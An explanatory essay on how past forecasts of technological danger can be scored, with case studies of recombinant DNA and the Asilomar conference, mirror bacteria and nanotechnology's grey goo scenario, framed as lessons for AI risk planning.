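# The track record of forecasts of technological danger, and what it implies for AI risk planning

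## How a forecast of danger can be right or wrong

A forecast of danger is a prediction that a technology will or may cause a particular harm. People have made such forecasts about aircraft, nuclear weapons, industrial pollution, computers and artificial intelligence (AI). Some came true, some failed, and others led to action that now makes them hard to judge. Governments, companies and charitable funders spend money on AI dangers that nobody has yet seen, and past forecasts are among the few sources of evidence on how well anyone can predict such dangers.

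Popular fear that technology would end civilization began just after the First World War, according to Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), an essay sceptical of such fears. By 1932 members of the British parliament were debating whether bombing would destroy civilization. Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, told them that the next war would wipe out European civilization, chiefly through air attack. Bombers did burn cities in the Second World War, but European civilization survived. Judging Baldwin's forecast simply right or wrong would discard most of what a planner could learn from the case.

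### Forecasts, warnings and conditions

Weather services distinguish forecasts from warnings. The *Warning Value Chain Glossary*, written for people who build storm and flood warning systems, defines a forecast as a statement of expected conditions for a specific period and area, and a public warning as a message that enables people at risk to take safety measures. The United Nations University's *What Is Impact-Based Early Warning and Why Does It Matter?* illustrates the difference with a householder who hears that heavy rain is coming but needs to know whether the house will flood. In the case of AI, "AI systems will become better at finding software flaws" is a forecast, while "Hospitals should keep offline copies of their records, because attackers will soon find flaws faster than hospitals can fix them" is a warning.

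A conditional forecast applies only if a condition is met, such as somebody building the technology or nobody acting against the danger, so it can be judged right or wrong only after checking whether that condition held. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, predicted a decline in population and industry if current growth trends continued unchanged. *What we got wrong*, a review of failed predictions by the European Union's Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), counts the report as an error. But according to Palladium, most wealthy countries ordered industry to clean up its waste during the 1970s, so at least the pollution trend did not continue unchanged.

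Newer work sometimes states the condition explicitly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated AI risks under two assumptions. Under "Business as Usual", organizations and governments add no new safeguards specific to AI, while under "Pragmatic Mitigations" they do. If governments act and the harm does not occur, an expert who gave a grim rating under "Business as Usual" was not wrong.

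Planners need three more terms. A threat model is a step-by-step account of how a system could cause a particular serious harm. For example, a criminal without training might get instructions from a chatbot, buy the materials, make a toxin and release it. People can test or block each step. A risk portfolio is the division of money, people and attention among dangers and protective measures. The residual category is the "everything else" entry on a list of dangers. If a funder believes that ten named dangers account for 80% of the chance of serious harm, the residual category holds the other 20%.

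People tend to leave that last entry empty. *Dark Speculation* (2025), a paper on analysing the risks of advanced AI, uses the writer Nassim Taleb's term "Lucretius problem" for the belief that the past already contains every harm that could occur. In ConnectSafely's *They Built What?!*, an internet-safety writer describes making this kind of mistake. The writer's 1994 guide to child safety online concentrated on risks that turned out to be rare and didn't cover cyberbullying, mental health or obsessive use.

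### Five questions for scoring a forecast

The five scoring questions are whether a forecast was right about the kind of harm, its mechanism, its size and its timing, and whether action changed the outcome.

Suppose a company starts selling a home battery. A fire engineer warns that within five years, house fires caused by overcharging will kill 1,000 people a year. For eight years little happens. Then batteries start catching fire because damp gets into their casings. The government orders sealed casings, and deaths settle at 40 a year. In a neighbouring country of the same size, with as many batteries but no such rule, deaths settle at 200 a year.

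| Question | Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Fatal house fires | Fatal house fires | Right |
| Mechanism | Overcharging | Damp in the casing | Wrong |
| Size | 1,000 deaths a year | 40 with the rule, about 200 without it | Five times too high |
| Timing | Within five years | Ninth year | Too early |
| Effect of action | None assumed | About 160 fewer deaths a year | Action changed the outcome |

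The engineer correctly predicted fires but blamed charging, when the cause was damp. A government that followed the engineer's reasoning would have paid for devices that limit charging, which do nothing against damp. Smoke alarms would have saved lives whatever started the fire. How much a forecaster needs to get right therefore depends on which protection the planner means to buy. In the size row, the forecast of 1,000 deaths a year was about five times too high, because about 200 people a year would have died without the sealed casings. Comparing the forecast with the 40 deaths a year that occurred would make it look 25 times too high, because that counts the lives saved by the casings as part of the engineer's error.

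Baldwin and the others who feared bombing predicted the kind of harm and its mechanism well, but its size badly. Palladium estimates that tanks, aircraft and the other new weapons probably caused less than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War, and notes that Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki regained their pre-war populations in about a decade. Errors of size often arise late in the reasoning. Paul Fischbeck, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, says the problem with many climate forecasts is the leap from a physical event to its consequences. The sea may rise as predicted while dikes and relocation prevent the catastrophic flood (*The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts* (2021)).

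Most predictions fall somewhere between entirely right and entirely wrong, as EUISS observes, but many are too vague to check. For example, a 2012 report for the European Union predicted that people would come to feel empowered as part of a global human community. A forecaster who is vague on all five questions deserves no credit when something bad later happens.

### False alarms, ignored warnings and surprises

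| | The danger was real | The danger was absent or far smaller than stated |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gave a credible warning | Correct warning (an ignored warning, if nobody acted in time) | False alarm |
| Nobody gave a warning | Surprise | Justified silence |

The columns show whether the danger was real, not whether harm occurred. Harm can be counted afterward, but establishing that a danger was real requires working out what would have happened without protective action, and most disputes about the record are about that. The term "regulatory false positive" is narrower than "false alarm". It covers only cases in which a government acted on a suspected risk that later evidence showed, with high confidence, not to exist. Researchers applied this test to a list of 88 alleged false alarms.

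A surprise is a harm that no one is known to have described before it appeared. Unintended harms are often not surprises. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews gives the example of a doctor who prescribes a painkiller and tells the patient not to drive, because drowsiness is an expected, though unintended, effect of the drug.

With a fixed amount of evidence, reducing missed dangers increases false alarms, and vice versa. Suppose an agency has a list of 100 suspected dangers, ten of them real, and knows only how strong the evidence is for each. If it acts only on strong evidence, it might miss five of the real dangers and act needlessly on five of the other 90. If it also acts on weaker evidence, it might miss only one but act needlessly on 30. Better evidence can reduce both kinds of error at once.

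According to Andrews, courts and legislatures usually wait for evidence of harm before they act. This keeps society from spending money on trivial worries, but it also means that help tends to come late. Precautionary rules, which are more common in Europe than in North America, allow action on less evidence.

The right threshold for acting on a warning depends on the costs of false alarms and missed dangers. If a measure costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million, it pays for itself whenever the chance of that loss is above 1%. An agency that buys 100 such measures, each against a separate danger with a 2% chance of being real, should expect 98 false alarms. It will have spent $100 million and prevented losses of about $200 million. A long run of false alarms is therefore poor evidence of bad judgement unless we also know the probabilities the forecasters stated and the cost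 of the precautions.

False alarms may also reduce trust, but the evidence is mixed. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tests the weather advice of AI chatbots against official alerts and counts both false alarms and false reassurance. It cites research on American counties which found that a county's actual rate of false alarms did not predict whether residents perceived many of them, but did predict how residents responded to warnings.

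### Forecasts that prevent what they predict

A self-defeating forecast fails because people believed it and prevented the harm. EUISS lists several candidates under "successful warnings". In 1987, governments banned chlorofluorocarbons, the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the depletion stopped. Acid rain declined after similar efforts. The list also includes the year 2000 computer problem, although Unintended Consequences' *The Self-Defeating Prophecy (and How it Works)* raises the question of how countries that prepared little fit this explanation.

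Many such failures happen because forecasters underestimate how hard people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming, a habit Schubert calls sleepwalk bias in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes using conditional forecasts instead. Suppose a government will act if forecasters put the chance of disaster at 50% or more, and that action would cut the chance from 80% to 10%. If forecasters announce 80%, the government acts and the chance falls to 10%. If they announce 10%, the government does nothing and the chance stays at 80%. No single number can be correct, but the conditional forecast "80% without action, 10% with it" is correct whatever the government does.

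A reader of that essay pointed out in a comment that when people respond gradually to a forecast, there is a single forecast that stays accurate once announced. For example, if the true chance is 60% minus half of the announced figure, forecasters can announce 40% and be right.

Any forecaster whose predicted disaster did not happen can claim that the warning prevented it. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would starve in the 1970s. Food production grew instead, and EUISS faults Ehrlich for treating human behaviour as fixed. But a warning prevents a disaster only if people act because of it. If farmers and plant breeders would have raised yields anyway, Ehrlich was simply wrong. A claim of prevention is credible when people acted before the expected harm and addressed its cause, and more credible if places that did less suffered more.

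### Which cases people remember

Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old fears of new technology, openly aims to calm present fears by displaying past ones, so it will contain few fears that came true. In *Will AI Destroy the World?*, Miron concludes from a handful of famous cases that catastrophic predictions generally overestimate harm and underestimate adaptation. But in several of those cases, people expected too little of a technology and were not warning of danger. Clifford Stoll doubted in 1995 that online commerce would work, Paul Krugman compared the internet's economic effect to that of the fax machine, and Steve Ballmer dismissed the iPhone. Miron's list also includes the 1960s fear that automation would bring mass unemployment, which was a warning of danger.

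People retell some past warnings because they are amusing, which favors false alarms. According to *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, people today often find the old worries about novels and radio funny. Nobody tells the story of thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, for a laugh. Selection can also favor warnings that came true. An investigator who starts from a disaster and searches backwards will nearly always find a memo or letter that foretold it, and will never come across the equally worried memos about things that went fine.

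The sample is also skewed toward confident forecasts. In *Apocalypse now?*, Rode and Fischbeck (2021) found that apocalyptic climate forecasts had a smaller presence online if they mentioned uncertainty. Scientists mentioned uncertainty in 81% of their forecasts, while other people did so in fewer than half. The forecasts that the public sees most, and later remembers as failures, therefore come disproportionately from people who aren't scientists.

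### Forecasts that nobody could live to confirm

A correct forecast of human extinction would leave no one to record it, so any tally of such forecasts will show no successes, whether the forecasters were poorly informed or were well informed and humanity got lucky. In 1963 the philosopher Bertrand Russell put the odds at about three to one against humanity surviving the century. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, cites this as an example of doomsayers' poor record, but Russell's odds still left a 25% chance of survival. Humanity's survival favors a forecaster who had put that chance at 95% over Russell by a factor of 3.8, which is evidence against his forecast but does not refute it.

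*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that survival also distorts the historical record of disasters. Suppose 1,000 inhabited planets each have a 50% chance of a giant volcanic eruption, and people have a 10% chance of surviving one. About 500 planets have an eruption, and people survive on about 50 of them. People also remain on the 500 planets without an eruption, so 550 planets have someone to study the past, and only 50 of those, or one in eleven, had an eruption. The true chance was one in two, 5.5 times as high. In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance of surviving it, survivors find one in their past with probability PQ / (1 − P + PQ). This probability falls further below P as the event becomes deadlier.

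Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The factor of 5.5 comes from assuming a known chance of eruption and calculating what record survivors would see, but real survivors have only the record and must infer the chance from it. If deadly eruptions were common, hardly any planet would still have people after many such periods, so long survival is strong evidence that they are rare. Over a long record, this evidence cancels out the bias from seeing only what survivors can see, and the observed frequency is a fair guide. In Thomas's example, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth should reach the same estimate as an Earthling from the same geological record.

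Thomas's reply is more convincing because it uses all the evidence that survivors have. But it offers limited comfort about technology, since the records are short and a machine that nobody has built has no record. If nuclear weapons had carried a 5% chance of human extinction in every year since 1945, the chance of surviving to 2026 would have been less than 2%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 44%. Survival so far is therefore strong evidence against a 5% annual risk but very weak evidence against a 1% risk.

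### The missing dataset

A complete list of past forecasts would remedy the problem of hand-picked cases. People concerned with AI risk have asked for a dataset of past claims that a new technology would bring catastrophe. It would note whether the technology's builders shared the fear and whether the argument would have stood up to scrutiny at the time. They found no such dataset, and none appears to have come out by December 2026.

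Nobody has counted all the forecasts of technological danger, so any failure rate quoted for them lacks a known denominator. The existing collections are partial. Rode and Fischbeck gathered 79 predictions of climate-caused apocalypse made since 1970, of which 48 had passed their dates by the end of 2020 without the predicted event. The average forecaster placed the catastrophe 22 years ahead before 2000 and 21 years ahead after it. This collection covers one subject and only its most extreme claims. Mullins, in a retrospective study for the funder Open Philanthropy, worked from 17 documents with the aim of analysing at least 400 long-range forecasts, but these concern technology in general. Boys Who Cried AI, a small website, lists 37 forecasts made between 1958 and 2026 about the arrival of human-level AI and the collapse of labour markets. It includes only forecasts that have failed or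 whose dates have not yet arrived, so it leaves out any that came true.

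## Recombinant DNA: a warning tested by experiment

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. A plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, carries the new gene into a bacterium, which passes it on when it divides. Drug companies now make insulin this way. In the early 1970s, some of the scientists who developed the technique feared that it would create new diseases. Their forecast is easier to score than most because they wrote it down, other researchers tested part of it on animals, and regulators later removed most of the precautions.

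### From one experiment to a worldwide pause

In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from the monkey virus SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. The virus seemed harmless in monkeys, but it caused tumours in mice and hamsters and had turned human cells cancerous in the test tube, according to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*. *E. coli* lives in the human gut, and Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that the altered bacteria would escape and spread a cancer-causing gene through the population. Berg at first saw no real danger but suspended the work that winter (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*).

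The technique soon became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a colleague, Ronald Davis, found that a single enzyme left "sticky" ends on any DNA it cut, so pieces from different species joined readily. In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer used this method to combine plasmids carrying genes for antibiotic resistance and grew them in *E. coli*. Other laboratories began asking for the plasmids, some to do the kind of tumour virus experiment that Berg had given up, and he recalled in Time's *Doomsday* that he "was really shocked."

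In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists, including Baltimore, Cohen and Boyer, published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which became known as the Berg letter. They asked scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself. They reasoned that *E. coli* can exchange genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a new gene might spread widely with unpredictable effects. They described the danger as a "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and called for experiments to measure it. Some scientists protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

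### The Asilomar meeting and containment

About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. They decided that most of the research should resume, with precautions matched to the estimated danger of each experiment. Legal and political concerns influenced them as well as evidence. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes how a law professor's talk on legal liability frightened the participants on the last evening. Many also hoped to avoid government regulation.

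The precautions were of two kinds. Physical containment keeps organisms inside the laboratory, while biological containment makes them unable to live outside it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out four levels:

- Minimal risk: laboratory coats, no eating or smoking, and prompt disinfection.
- Low risk: also no sucking of liquids into glass tubes by mouth, and safety cabinets for work likely to produce a fine spray.
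- Moderate risk: also gloves, lower air pressure inside the laboratory so that air flows in and not out, and weakened bacteria.
- High risk: also airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of air and waste, and bacteria that had passed rigorous tests.

They put off some experiments altogether, including cloning toxin genes and DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They also ruled out growing more than ten litres of bacteria able to make harmful products.

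The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, issued guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK1 required K-12, the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel. EK2 required a form of K-12 so weakened that only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required feeding tests in animals to confirm the low survival rate.

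The scientists wanted both kinds of containment and a limit on volume because some bacteria would survive a spill even of an EK2 strain. A millilitre of dense culture holds about a billion bacteria, of which about ten would survive. A ten-litre spill would leave about 100,000. In some conditions, more than one in 100 million could survive. The geneticist George Church told Grace that his group had later retested strains of this kind, which cannot make a nutrient they need, and found that they could live on the contents of burst wild bacteria.

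The choice of level for each experiment was largely a matter of judgement. Even according to the guidelines, the hazards could for the moment only be "guessed at, speculated about, or voted on", a passage quoted by a speaker in The Harvard Crimson's *Should Recombinant DNA Work End?* (1976).

### Feeding a virus to mice

Researchers at the NIH then tested the original fear directly. They chose polyoma, a virus similar to SV40 that easily infects mice and causes tumours in hamsters but is not thought to harm people. They put its complete genome into plasmids and the plasmids into weakened *E. coli*, then gave mice the live bacteria by mouth or injection. If working viral DNA got out of the bacteria and into a mouse's cells, the virus would multiply and the mouse would make antibodies, which a blood test could detect. This tested several steps of Pollack's threat model at once: whether the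 bacteria could carry the virus's genes into an animal, release them and start an infection.

A negative result would mean little if polyoma DNA couldn't infect mice even without the bacteria, so the team also tested the bare DNA. In *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters*, Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found that injected DNA was 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient than whole virus particles at infecting mice. It still infected them at doses between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram, roughly 20 million to 200 million copies of the genome. But mice that ate micrograms of it, at least 1,000 times the dose that infected by injection, did not become infected, evidently because digestion was a strong barrier.

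Mice that ate the live bacteria did not become infected either. Some injections of purified recombinant DNA did cause infection, mainly when the DNA contained two copies of the viral genome end to end, because a mouse cell could then recover one complete copy. The spliced viral DNA could therefore still infect mice, but bacteria in the gut were a very poor way of delivering it.

Critics thought the researchers had chosen an easy test. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows, drawing on the work of Susan Wright, a historian of the controversy, quotes the transcript of a planning meeting. One participant conceded that using known disease-causing bacteria made more scientific sense but would be a political mistake. Another called the exercise "molecular politics, not molecular biology". Meadows also writes that some animals developed tumours and that no major journal published this result.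 The same team did publish a study of tumours in hamsters in *Science* in September 1979, which weakens the charge of concealment. The complaint about the choice of bacteria is stronger, because an experiment with a weak strain cannot show that a hardy one would be safe. In other tests, even weakened strains survived in people at higher levels than predicted.

The NIH relaxed its rules anyway, with a major revision in December 1978 and further changes every few months. In September 1979 its advisory committee voted to exempt most work with *E. coli* K-12. At least one member objected that nobody had checked whether the strains passed genes to anaerobes, which make up most of the bacteria in the gut. K-12 was still among the exemptions in the guidelines published in the Federal Register (1994). By 2015, according to Grace, the guidelines placed few constraints on recombinant DNA research.

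### What half a century of use adds

The best evidence that the fear was mistaken is the safety record after the rules were gone. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. Suppose there were 100 million, each with the same small chance *p* of causing a noticeable outbreak. The chance of seeing none would be (1 − *p*)^100,000,000, which falls below 5% once *p* exceeds about three in 100 million. The average experiment must therefore have been extremely safe. The calculation is weaker evidence against harms that might have gone unnoticed, such as a slight rise in bowel cancer, and few laboratories monitored their workers for long.

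Grace concludes that the dangers which motivated the Asilomar meeting were "close to non-existent". By the definition in the previous section, the main forecast was therefore a false alarm rather than a self-defeating forecast, because the harm did not occur even after the precautions ended. This reasoning does not cover the experiments that the Asilomar scientists considered most dangerous. Special rules for work on toxins and highly dangerous microbes remained in place, and they may partly explain the absence of accidents there. Researchers can also create a dangerous organism by accident. Church gives the example of researchers who added an immune-system gene to mousepox virus, expecting to make it less harmful, but instead made it more harmful.

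The precautions did have one lasting benefit, which was to make researchers handle microbes more safely. Biochemists had rushed into the field with little training in this, and Berg recalled students pouring gallons of culture down the drain. Yi reports that when Berg had his laboratory's staff tested after a first, smaller Asilomar meeting in 1973, every one of them had antibodies to SV40. Nobody had fallen ill, but the virus was plainly getting into people without recombinant DNA. The safer habits required by the new rules also protected researchers from natural microbes that were more dangerous than anything they were splicing. The pause was useful only if the specific fear was right, but better laboratory practice is a general-purpose measure, one that protects against many dangers, including ones nobody has listed.

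### Should the scientists have known better?

Many of Berg's colleagues later said that they should have. Some arguments for safety were available in 1975. Bernard Davis, a Harvard microbiologist, reasoned that artificial organisms would compete badly with natural ones, which evolution had already adapted to their surroundings. Microbiologists also knew from experience that laboratory mutants were usually weak. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the Berg letter but soon turned against it. At Asilomar, Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the organizers' statement. By 1977 several early supporters of the pause had also changed their minds, citing the growing number of experiments with no sign of harm.

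Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025) reports that Berg did not want to say whether he regretted speaking out. But 25 years after the meeting, he had said that although the scientists had overestimated the risks, caution was sensible because they had no data. The astronomer Martin Rees likewise argues that the risk was uncertain at the time. Scientists did not yet know one of the most reassuring facts, that microbes in nature constantly take up foreign DNA.

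Grace leaves the dispute open, partly because the two sides may be answering different questions: whether the scientists reasoned badly from what they knew, and whether they should have found out more before raising the alarm. Grace also doubts that today's scientists are much better judges of the first question, because they know more facts than scientists did in 1975 but may not reason any better.

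Berg recalled that the committee's members thought the experiments probably carried little or no risk, but none of them would say the risk was zero. Even a small chance of disaster can justify a short pause. Nobody wrote down a probability, however, so we cannot tell whether the committee was well calibrated. The harm from its caution is easier to judge. Watson recalled a delay of about two years, which held up useful research but hurt nobody directly, unlike the American swine flu programme of 1976, which vaccinated millions of people against an epidemic that never arrived.

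Scientists also tended to consider their own experiments safe and other people's risky, as Berg, Watson and another organizer, Maxine Singer, all observed. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had affected his own work. In this case an outsider to the project raised the alarm, but outsiders prompted few of the later decisions, because most of the people who set the rules wanted to do the research.

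### What the meeting left out

The Asilomar organizers excluded weapons and the genetic engineering of humans because they felt they had no control over the first and no special authority on the second. Ethan Signer, whose class Mertz took at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had already discussed military and eugenic uses of gene manipulation. One of Asilomar's working groups wrote that military applications were perhaps the greatest potential hazard and called for a treaty to ban them.

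The Soviet Union was starting a secret programme of this kind at about the same time. After its collapse, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used recombinant DNA to make microbes more infectious, more virulent and resistant to antibiotics and vaccines. The Berg letter had asked researchers not to do experiments that might create antibiotic resistance by accident. Church thinks the Asilomar scientists should have worried about deliberate misuse instead, a concern that has returned in forecasts of AI-assisted biological attack. But David Baltimore, one of the organizers, told Grace that natural organisms were still the more promising weapons, and that concern about engineered ones had probably drawn attention away from natural ones. Nobody is known to have attacked people with a recombinant microbe. The danger of a weapons programme was real and had been foreseen, but its consequences have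 so far been much smaller than they might have been.

Human genetic engineering took longer to arrive. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos, making changes that their own children could inherit. Scientists and ethicists had debated that prospect since before Asilomar, so it was not a surprise in the sense used here. But the 1976 guidelines dealt with containment and offered little protection against this kind of editing.

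Gene therapy, which treats disease by putting genes into a patient's cells, came up at Asilomar mainly as a benefit. In 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old in an American trial, died from an immune reaction to the virus that carried the gene. In French and British trials for a severe immune deficiency, about a quarter of 20 boys later developed leukaemia because the carrier virus had inserted itself next to a gene that controls cell growth. Cancer caused by spliced viral DNA is close to what Pollack had feared in 1971, but it reached people through medical treatment rather than escaped gut bacteria. One Asilomar working group partly foresaw the danger, noting that using animal viruses to carry genes would bring additional hazards. However, laboratory safety levels could not protect patients who were deliberately given the virus.

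Reassessments for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025 focused on this narrowness. At a meeting at Asilomar that year, one of the five themes was engineered organisms intended for release, such as crops or bacteria that clean up pollution. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, a page by one of that theme's organizers, argues that the 1975 approach equated containment with safety, which cannot work for organisms meant to live outdoors. Yi stresses commerce. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause, and scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, broke the safety rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Grace found that scientists and companies widely followed the guidelines. That may be true of routine work, but the insulin case suggests that compliance was weakest in the work with the greatest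 rewards.

### Scoring the forecast

| Question | Forecast, 1971–1975 | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of harm | Cancer or untreatable infection from escaped bacteria | No documented case; cancers in gene therapy patients | Wrong for the laboratory |
| Mechanism | New genes spread through gut bacteria | Bacteria do exchange genes, but laboratory strains compete badly and deliver viral DNA poorly | Wrong overall, though one step was right |
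| Size | Possibly very large, with no stated probability | None detected | Far too high, if read as a prediction |
| Timing | Immediate, from experiments already planned | Nothing in 50 years | Wrong |
| Effect of action | Precautions would reduce the danger | No harm after most rules ended; safer laboratories | Little effect on the feared harm |

These scores apply to the accident that the scientists described. Counting the Soviet programme and the gene therapy deaths would raise the score for the kind of harm, but Asilomar's main recommendations addressed neither.

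### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* used much the same method against a danger that did not yet exist. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms that mirror each other, and life uses only one form of each. Its proteins are built from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have all of these reversed. Immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect it, and viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it. The scientists feared that such a bacterium could spread through people, animals and plants with few natural enemies. Some of them had been working toward mirror cells themselves, and the group asked that nobody create a mirror bacterium unless strong evidence showed it would be safe.

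As at Asilomar, the warning about mirror bacteria came from people in the field who were prepared to give up their own experiments. But the Berg letter concerned work that laboratories could do within weeks, and Grace found no sign that Asilomar prepared for any risk more than 15 years away. The mirror bacteria group thought the technology was at least a decade off. That makes a pause less disruptive, since no company yet depends on the product and chemists can continue to study mirror-image molecules, which may yield longer-lasting drugs. The forecast also depends on somebody building the organism.

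The polyoma experiment has no safe equivalent for mirror bacteria. Researchers can check whether immune cells detect isolated mirror molecules, or whether ordinary bacteria can live on the nutrients that a mirror bacterium could use. But they cannot feed a complete mirror bacterium to mice without first making the organism they fear. Containment is also less reassuring. Grace considers a laboratory from which organisms escape about once a month, and rules that halve the chance of escape. The rules halve the harm if the organisms cause stomach aches, but only delay disaster by about a month if a single escape is enough to devastate civilization.

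## Nanotechnology: warnings about machines that were not built

Nanotechnology is the making of materials and devices with parts measured in nanometres, or billionths of a metre. It led to two forecasts of danger. The first was about tiny machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed all life, and nobody has built such a machine. The second was about microscopic carbon fibres that factories were already producing, some of which have since caused cancer in laboratory animals.

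### Assemblers and grey goo

In 1986 the American engineer Eric Drexler published *Engines of Creation*, a book about machines called molecular assemblers, which would build objects by placing atoms, or small groups of atoms, one after another. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces Drexler's design, a box smaller than a living cell with a stubby arm about a hundred atoms long and a tape that holds the instructions. With the right instructions, chemicals and energy, an assembler could build another assembler.

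Drexler estimated that the whole machine would need fewer than 150 million atoms, and assumed a billion to leave a wide margin. Assembling a million atoms a second, it would copy itself in 1,000 seconds. Every copy would also make copies, so the number of machines would double every 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 68.7 billion. A billion carbon atoms weigh about 2 × 10^−17 kilograms, so together the machines would weigh a tonne after about 65 doublings, or 18 hours, and as much as the Earth after about 138 doublings, or 38 hours.

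The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the machines never run out of materials or energy. Drexler pointed out that bacteria copy themselves about as fast in good conditions, yet they have not buried the planet, because their food runs out and other organisms eat them. The forecast therefore also depended on artificial replicators doing better outdoors than living things. Drexler argued that "plants" with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants, and that tough, omnivorous "bacteria" could "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He had no machine to test, whereas Bernard Davis, who had argued the opposite about recombinant bacteria, could point to weak laboratory mutants.

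The scenario became known as grey goo. Drexler's forecast was conditional. If somebody built the replicators, they might be unstoppable, "at least if we make no preparation".

### How the warning spread

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wider public in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He grouped nanotechnology with genetic engineering and robotics because all three could produce things that copy themselves. He reasoned that one such machine can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also feared deliberate attacks, because a small group might need only knowledge to misuse the new technologies, while nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities.

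Joy also thought the breakthrough that would make assemblers possible was "quite likely within the next 20 years", or by about 2020. Physicists had earlier persuaded him that nanotechnology would not work any time soon. He changed his mind in 1999, when the physicist Brosl Hasslacher told him that molecular electronics, which uses single molecules as parts of circuits, had become practical. Joy expected molecular electronics to become enormously profitable within a decade and to draw investment into all of nanotechnology. He took its progress as a sign that assemblers were close, but using a molecule to switch a current on and off is a different task from picking up atoms and building things with them. Neither the assemblers nor the profits he expected arrived.

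Joy proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research on self-replicating technologies. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions had first alarmed Joy, shared his assumption that the machines were coming but disagreed about what to do. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, called such technologies inevitable and recommended ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

Fiction then made the danger more vivid. In Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey*, as University of Toronto Magazine describes it, swarms of tiny flying robots infect people and melt them. MURS's *Nanosciences et nanotechnologies* (2006), a French review, reports that the novel influenced Prince Charles to raise the possibility of grey goo destroying life on Earth. That account is second-hand, and the prince wrote in July 2004 that he had never used the expression "grey goo". *When small is not always beautiful*,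 an article from August 2004, reports that he made a more modest comparison that July, suggesting that without proper supervision nanotechnology could "offer similar upsets" to thalidomide.

On 29 July 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering published a joint report, *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*. In an annex on self-replicating robots, they reported no evidence in the scientific literature that such machines were possible at the nanoscale, and no interest among mainstream scientists or companies in developing them. In the main text, they called instead for immediate research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, and for rules to control people's exposure to them.

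### Factories in place of free-living machines

By then Drexler had also turned against the scenario. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix, research director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, published the paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. They accepted that the laws of physics allowed runaway replicators but argued that they would be of no use in manufacturing.

A machine that could operate in the wild would have to find its own raw materials and energy, and carry its own instructions and chemical processing equipment, all in a space smaller than a cell. A factory fixed to a table needs none of this, because its owner supplies purified chemicals, electricity and instructions. It is easier to design, makes products more efficiently, and stops when someone cuts off the supply. An engineer who wanted cheap goods would therefore build the factory, and nobody would produce grey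 goo by accident while developing it.

Manufacturing capacity could grow exponentially even without free-living machines. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology's *Safe Utilization of Nanotechnology* considers a tabletop factory that could copy itself in an hour. One factory could become nearly 17 million (2^24) in a day if its owners could supply enough chemicals and power. The owners could then switch all of the factories to making weapons. Phoenix and Drexler considered such deliberate abuse a more serious danger than a runaway accident, and the Center rated grey goo as unlikely but possible.

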